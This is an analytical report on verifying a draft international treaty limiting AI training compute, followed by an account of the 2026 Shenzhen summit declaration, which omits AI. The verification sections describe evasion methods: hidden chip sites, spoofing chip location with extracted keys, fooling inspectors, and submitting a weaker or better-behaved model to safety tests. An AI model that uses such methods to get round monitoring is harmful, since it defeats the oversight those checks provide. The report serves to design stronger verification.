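The draft treaty is most vulnerable to cheating at sites with around 1,000 chips. Foreign intelligence agencies might miss such a site, and it could exceed the draft's limit in under two weeks. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same site would need more than three years, and foreign agencies could concentrate on much larger sites. The 1963 test ban treaty made a similar compromise when it left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But the higher limit would permit training runs larger than GPT-5's. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower limit because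 nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

The two-year figure also depends on each group working alone. Rahman, who works at the same institute, calculates that a developer could link small groups over ordinary internet connections and pass the draft's training limit sooner. Under the draft, linked chips count as a single group, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. He recommends countermeasures that include whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

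### What inspectors would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one state could check where another's chips are, whether those chips are training a large model, and whether a safety test used the right model.

Inspectors could start verifying the location of chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. A state could evade them by not declaring a data centre. In the future, chips might report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a server within two thousandths of a second must be within about 200 kilometres of it. However, each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could have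 another machine answer while the chip worked somewhere else.

It is harder to establish whether known chips are training a large model. The operator could, for example, account for all its computing time and show that too little remains for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9 per cent of that total, so an operator that accounted for 96 per cent of its computing time would not have ruled out a violation. If the run could be spread over a year, the unexplained share would have to stay below about 0.3 per cent.

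Inspectors could check such accounts by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need computers that both governments trust not to leak the operator's secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical. In one version, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slower connection can carry text answers to customers, but not the constant exchange of data that large-scale training normally requires. This limit needs only small changes to existing equipment, though training methods that require less communication would weaken it.

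When one government tests another's model, the owner might submit a weaker or better-behaved version than the one it uses. A secure area inside the chip could run only code that both sides have approved and confirm that the tested model matches the one in use. Simple versions of this technology are close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. The tests are also immature, so even a correctly verified result might be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

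They conclude that most of these methods need years of development, but that inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. A treaty that relied on such inspectors would be possible sooner, but it would be more intrusive and put more secrets at risk.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining six methods so that each can catch what another misses. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far above the draft's threshold for registration.

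| Layer | What it could detect | How a state might evade it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from the operator's declaration | Hide a flaw in the chip's design | Basic versions only |
| Network taps between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Disguise the traffic | Needs development |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the operator declared | Prepare code and data that fool inspectors who repeat a job | Needs development |
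| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Use a few loyal people | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Train staff to lie | Yes |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including secret sites | Conceal the project | Yes |

If each of the six verification layers had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, a cheating state would escape detection 1.6 per cent of the time. With only the three layers that exist today, it would escape 12.5 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the true chance of escape with today's layers is probably higher, because they can fail together for the same reason. A government that staffed a secret site with a small, loyal team would reduce the chances of both a whistleblower and a revealing interview.

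Operators could add some versions of network taps and sensors to chips they already own. Better security inside the chips would leave less room for error but might require replacing much of the existing stock. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in controls that could resist a capable state, and expected such controls to take another two to five years.

One later proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would keep evidence of everything that crosses this link and check the operator's account against it. This avoids monitoring each chip separately, but it can't reveal undeclared data centres.

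### Finding hidden chips

Undeclared chips may be the largest gap in the scheme. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the proposed measures apply to facilities that inspectors already know about. If the limits were lowered, they expect that controls on known facilities and new chips would keep working, but that the search for hidden chips would become unmanageable.

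Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Intelligence agencies could do better, because Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the Chinese government gathered even 10,000 of these at a secret site, it could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day.

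Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A state might try to hide that equipment by building data centres underwater. Teague (2026) notes in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that it remains unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train frontier models.

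Hidden stocks of AI chips should matter less over time if inspectors can track new chips, because AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years. Tracking is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too.

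Taiwan's role creates a diplomatic problem because Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Cheating and unequal enforcement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty and then break it. They say American courts and regulators would hold American companies to the rules, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They compare this with Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements and with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, which they say other countries knew about but lacked the will to respond to.

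The draft addresses part of this objection, since the United States would check China's conduct with its own inspectors and intelligence services. But even with the draft's promise of asylum, a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a much greater risk than an American, who could go to a journalist, a lawyer or a member of Congress. Whistleblowing and interviews are among the few verification methods available now, and both would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. Monitoring devices would work more equally in the two countries, but most of them don't exist yet.

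The Versailles comparison raises the question of how governments would respond to a detected violation. Even if a treaty requires inspections, it can't make a government risk a confrontation over what inspectors find. The veto in the draft's Executive Council makes this problem worse.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors would have nothing to see, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They say Anthropic's Claude 4.7 wrote most of the part of the article containing this passage. The argument is correct for rules about how people use a model but much weaker against limits on large-scale training, because the chips in a site with 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, as much as roughly 60,000 average American homes.

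Their own alternative is for the United States to deny China advanced chips and the machines for making them, which also depends on tracking physical equipment. A government that can track chips closely enough to keep them out of China can also help inspectors count them. If smugglers can hide chips from those inspectors, they can also get them into China.

### Better methods and a lost lead

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a fixed limit on training computation would soon permit models it was meant to prevent.

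| Years after the start | Calculation for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |

After four years, a model of that ability would need barely enough computation to require approval. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

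This is why the draft restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call unfortunate but necessary. The research rules are meant to keep the chip limits effective, but they are the hardest part of the treaty to verify and so the easiest to break. The technical body could also lower the limits, and in an emergency its head could do so alone for 30 days, but each reduction would give inspectors more small sites to find.

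The United States would have to give up much of its lead, which the draft lists as a drawback. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind, and that slowing everyone down helps whoever is catching up. Scher and colleagues reply that a lead in a race to superintelligence is worthless if the winner cannot control what it builds. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

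The two sides disagree mainly about the size of that danger. A government accepts a limit only if it expects to lose more from the disaster than it would gain from going ahead. People who think extinction very unlikely will see the draft as a gift to China, while those who take the 10 per cent figure seriously could accept imperfect verification, since even a treaty that only delayed a secret project might be better than an open race.

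### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state came close to decisive superiority through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking its data centres. Each state would know this and so hold back. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

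Deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to wreck them has the advantage that no government has to sign an agreement or admit inspectors. A government that distrusts treaties can still believe that its rival would rather wreck such a project than let it succeed.

But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Hidden chips are therefore as much a problem for deterrence as for a treaty, and deterrence lacks the registers and inspections that would help to find them. The trigger is also less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because an attack on a missile silo is obvious, whereas progress towards superintelligence may look like the ordinary release of a better model. A nervous government might strike too early, or mistake an accidental intrusion by an AI agent for the start of a sabotage campaign. And if the developer has copied the model weights to another country, destroying the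 data centre delays the developer but doesn't remove the model.

The draft treaty contains a similar threat in Article XII, but sets conditions for it. A country that attacks must publicly name its target and state what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that either China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on one of its data centres as legitimate enforcement. Between nuclear powers, enforcement would probably have to stop at sanctions and cyberattacks.

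### Calls to pace development

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely. Scher and colleagues then wrote their draft treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a less demanding proposal in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according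 to ETV Bharat, and Trump has rejected global regulation.

Evaluators inside companies could provide early practice in some of the work that treaty inspectors would do. But they would answer to neither rival government. Nor does an American company's promise, or coordination on speed between American companies, reassure Washington about China.

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty. It would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on services such as power grids and hospitals. Secure lines between officials and yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems would follow, and binding limits would come only later. The Lima statement and the planned incident channel resemble the early steps.

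Another early step would be advance notice of large training runs. Unlike a missile test, a training run is not visible from outside, so other states could do little to check these notices without some monitoring inside the data centre. A few volunteered sites would be enough to test the network taps and power sensors that a larger treaty would need.

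## The Shenzhen summit of the United States, China and Russia

A gradual route to an AI treaty would begin with joint declarations. Presidents Donald Trump of the United States, Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia issued one on 19 November 2026 at a meeting in Shenzhen, in southern China, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), it was the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' heads of state. Their diplomats had reportedly spent weeks discussing a commitment that combined AI security and nuclear questions, so the meeting was a good test of whether the first ranks with the second. The declaration covers nuclear war and proliferation but does not mention AI.

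### The talks before the summit

About a week before the summit, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three governments were discussing AI in nuclear command and control. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, an Azerbaijani summary of the report, quotes a source as saying that negotiators were concentrating on subjects where they could reach consensus, particularly AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had also discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* says the aim is to set rules that prevent automated decisions on using nuclear weapons.

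A promise limited to that decision would have been modest, because Biden and Xi had already made one in Lima in 2024 and Russia had made a similar promise in some form. Restrictions on the command systems themselves would go much further, since they could cover the software that detects attacks and drafts options. The summaries of the newspaper's report mention both ideas, so it is unclear how much the negotiators were seeking.

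Talks about AI in nuclear command had a practical attraction for Beijing because they would let China discuss nuclear weapons with the other two countries without discussing how many it has. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) reports that the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said that China also saw progress on nuclear and strategic matters as a way to steady its relations with Washington.

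No government seems to have confirmed the talks on AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it was in contact with Moscow and Washington about a meeting. The report also said that the negotiators had dropped Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons from the agenda, but the presidents ended up discussing Ukraine and the Korean peninsula, so that claim was either wrong or soon out of date.

The same newspaper had published a similar story three years earlier. Just before the two presidents met in California in November 2023, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, reported that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. After the meeting, Asia Times could not tell from the official statements whether the two sides were close to a joint declaration. The presidents made the nuclear pledge a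 year later, in Lima, but not the one on autonomous weapons. The November 2026 report may therefore describe real talks that had not finished in time.

### What the declaration contains

The declaration is about 220 words long in Xinhua's English *Full text* (2026) and has four points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, larger supplies of refined petroleum products, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

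The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published a version of the declaration. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the versions are similar and differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries. The absence of AI is therefore unlikely to be a translation error.

The nuclear commitments also have little substance. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. Ozimek traces the sentence on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly endorsed it in 1985. The only new element is the promise of a three-way dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented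 summit* (2026) notes that the promise includes no date. It also reports that Putin admitted that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

AI could still enter the new dialogue as a nuclear risk. If warning software can produce a false alarm, a diplomat can raise that risk under the fourth point as it is worded. But AI would then be one item on a nuclear agenda, which would exclude dangers unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as the theft of a model or an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital network.

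### What each leader said, and where

The leaders talked about AI at several meetings on the same day, and press reports tend not to distinguish between them. According to Lebanon24, a Lebanese news site, Trump and Xi first attended the APEC session with the other Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump then met Putin, then Xi, before all three presidents met together.

| Meeting on 19 November | Remarks on AI | Joint text |
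|---|---|---|
| APEC session | Trump rejects international rules that would restrict advanced models | Not a three-way text |
| Trump and Xi | Xi wants AI kept under human control; Trump favours minimal safeguards | None published |
| Trump, Xi and Putin | Putin calls for cooperation on AI governance | Declaration without AI |

Trump rejected international rules on AI at the APEC session, whereas Xi has called for cooperation on AI safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi had already promoted cooperation on AI the day before the session (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

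Trump was more accommodating in private with Xi. Xi told him that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they both thought safeguards were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

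His descriptions soon became more ambitious. He told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the White House on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Since the two presidents had not defined even the minimal safeguards, his stronger words probably do not reflect a more detailed agreement.

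Trump's refusal of global rules is consistent with this, because he can oppose international limits on American companies and still accept a few rules agreed with China alone. But he seems to have treated AI as a trade issue rather than a counterpart to nuclear weapons. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reports that he told Xi they should cooperate more on farm products, energy and superintelligence.

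The three presidents met for an hour and a half. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *习近平主持中俄美元首会晤* (2026), only Putin mentions AI, calling for more international cooperation on governing it. Xi proposed that the three countries set up a mechanism for preventing crises and communicating during them, so that they would misjudge each other less often. Such a mechanism could also carry warnings about AI incidents, but the declaration does not include the proposal. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit positive, constructive, fruitful* (2026), Xi does not mention AI either when he sums up what the three had agreed.

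Putin gave reporters a fuller account, saying that the three presidents had discussed AI and broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of it to prevent security threats. In the headline of *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), the Russian business news agency Prime announced that the leaders had agreed on the safe use of AI. That is more than Putin claimed, since he did not say which uses he meant or what anyone would do about them. His account is plausible, but neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor the declaration records a shared view on AI.

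### An unwritten promise on military AI

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that people would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI would not carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

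As worded, this is much wider than the Lima statement on nuclear use, but Bessent's two formulas differ in what they forbid. The first would forbid a drone from identifying and destroying an enemy lorry without human approval, because that is a military decision. The second might allow it, because the strike is hardly a major military action. Bessent also described the promise as a ban on launching a major operation without human involvement. A general could comply with that version by ordering an offensive in which machines then chose every target.

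The narrower readings fit American plans better. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. A rule requiring a person to take part in every military decision would severely restrict such a command, while a rule about launching major operations would hardly affect it.

The Chinese account quoted by Rediff is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for human control of AI in general, but the account doesn't mention a joint rule for armed forces. Frudd asked the White House for more details about the agreement and had received no answer by publication. Bessent's statement is good evidence that the subject came up and that Washington wanted credit for the result, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would accept the same wording, and it doesn't bind Russia.

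### Where Russia is needed

Russia matches the United States in nuclear weapons but not in AI. At his press conference in Shenzhen, Putin claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in the field and companies active in many countries, according to Prime. He gave no measure of these advantages, and no Russian company builds a frontier model. A year earlier he was more defensive. In TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*, he calls Russia's own generative AI a matter of national sovereignty, partly because such models can influence how people see the world.

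Trump told reporters on 20 November that the United States led in AI, with China second, and suggested that no other country was close. If he is right, Washington and Beijing can settle many questions about AI without Moscow. The table shows which ones.

| Subject | Is a US–China agreement enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launches | No | Russia has the largest arsenal |
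| AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command | No | Russia could be the attacker or the target |
| Notices of AI incidents | Only partly | A stray agent could enter a Russian network |
| Tests and safeguards for frontier models | Largely | American and Chinese companies build them |
| Protection of model weights | Only partly | Russian spies or criminals might steal them |

Russia has almost half of the three countries' nuclear warheads, which is reason enough to include it in any promise about nuclear launches. A promise between only the United States and China would leave those warheads out. It would also do little to reassure an American president who saw a Russian missile on radar and did not know whether a person had ordered the launch.

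The incident channel also leaves out Russia. If an American company's AI agent strayed into a Russian early-warning network, the arrangement with China would not help. Washington could notify Moscow through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, if both sides were still willing to use the link. China would need its own arrangement with Russia, or the three-way mechanism that Xi proposed.

Russia has resisted written rules in this area. Fakti.bg describes Moscow as cautious before the summit about formal restrictions on nuclear command systems, because they could limit its military freedom of action. In December 2025 Russia voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and two others on military AI. It is also absent from a non-binding document on human control of "all actions" concerning nuclear use, which a conference in Seoul adopted in September 2024. That absence is weaker evidence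 of its views, since Fortune (2024) reported that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

### The United Nations, Britain and France

China would rather see countries write the rules for AI at the UN. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, finds that the US and Chinese governments disagree about the UN's role and the values the rules should reflect. In a UN process, China has the support of many developing countries and Washington has less control. The Shenzhen declaration promises UN reform but gives the UN no task in AI.

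A less flattering explanation of China's preference is that it is more interested in multilateral discussion than in limits on its military options. Analysts cited by Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, took this view of China's absence from the American-led declaration, which 45 countries joined in November 2023. China also declined to sign the Seoul document in September 2024, but agreed to the Lima statement two months later. It may have objected to the forum in Seoul, or to the wording, since "all actions" covers far more than the decision to launch. Either way, China will sometimes accept a narrow promise about AI outside the UN if its partner is the United States.

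Britain and France did not take part in the Shenzhen summit, although both had joined the other three recognised nuclear powers in the January 2022 statement on nuclear war. Their policy on human control covers more than the Lima statement does. If the three largest powers later agree on a formula limited to the launch decision, they might weaken that broader standard. Including Britain and France could also help, because Russia wants them in any comprehensive nuclear treaty and might find a five-power text on AI easier to accept than a three-power one.

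The five may already be discussing the subject. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, the Arms Control Association has reported that they are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI risks within the NPT review process. The article also claims that no nuclear-armed state supported the 2025 UN resolution, which would mean China did not vote for it. The article gives no voting record, and the site is a weak source, so both claims need confirmation.

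### Why the declaration leaves out AI

None of the three governments has explained the omission. The evidence supports some explanations better than others.

Russian reluctance is the explanation with the most direct support, from the reported caution before the summit and the votes at the UN. Putin's readiness to talk about AI in Shenzhen is consistent with this, because a government can favour cooperation on AI in general and still refuse rules for its own nuclear command. However, nobody has reported that Russia removed a sentence on AI from a draft.

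Trump's dislike of global regulation, also well documented, explains only part of the gap. He objected to rules on developing advanced models, whereas a sentence on human control over nuclear launches would have cost American companies nothing. Bessent boasted of a broader promise the next day. Trump's position could have kept out a general clause on AI governance, of the kind Putin seemed to want, but probably not a clause on nuclear command.

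Washington and Beijing may have preferred to deal with AI between themselves. Xi raised human control with Trump, but the accounts of the three-way meeting don't show him raising it there. The two countries already have an AI dialogue and a planned incident channel, and neither has much to gain by giving Russia a say in them. This explanation fits the day's events well, but the evidence is circumstantial.

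Haste and low ambition played some part, since the diplomats were still settling the agenda in the final week and Putin himself described the result as modest. They did, however, include petroleum products. The parties may also have disagreed over what to call AI. In September each side could publish its own text with its own term, but a joint declaration needs a single term. This is speculation, as no report mentions such a dispute.

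The visit took place during a dispute over technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, and Nvidia, the main American chip designer, was already caught up in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. Bessent therefore leads the AI dialogue with China while running a department that helped tighten the controls. This must have made the talks harder, but there is no sign that it caused AI to be removed from the declaration. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the Nvidia affair.

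### After the summit

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the meeting that the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. By early December, no government appeared to have announced a date for the nuclear dialogue or a three-way meeting on AI. A week after warning of threats to security, Putin emphasised the technology's benefits at an AI conference on 26 November. According to Prime, he said that broad cooperation on using AI, including in social services, had been a focus of the APEC summit.

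The nuclear dialogue has little to build on. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials last held a meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In 2026 they did meet quietly at multilateral gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Washington and Moscow met three times under Biden for a dialogue on strategic stability, which Washington broke off after the invasion of Ukraine.

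The one hint of movement in Shenzhen was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump told Fox News, however, that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. That cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times China's current stockpile, but Trump called it "a hard thing" to do.

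The declaration thus gave nuclear weapons a place it did not give AI, although Washington and Beijing have more regular contact on AI. The two governments held a formal session on AI in September 2026 but have not held one on nuclear arms control for three years. China refused to continue the 2023 nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could abandon the new AI dialogue for the same reason, including any discussion of AI in nuclear command.
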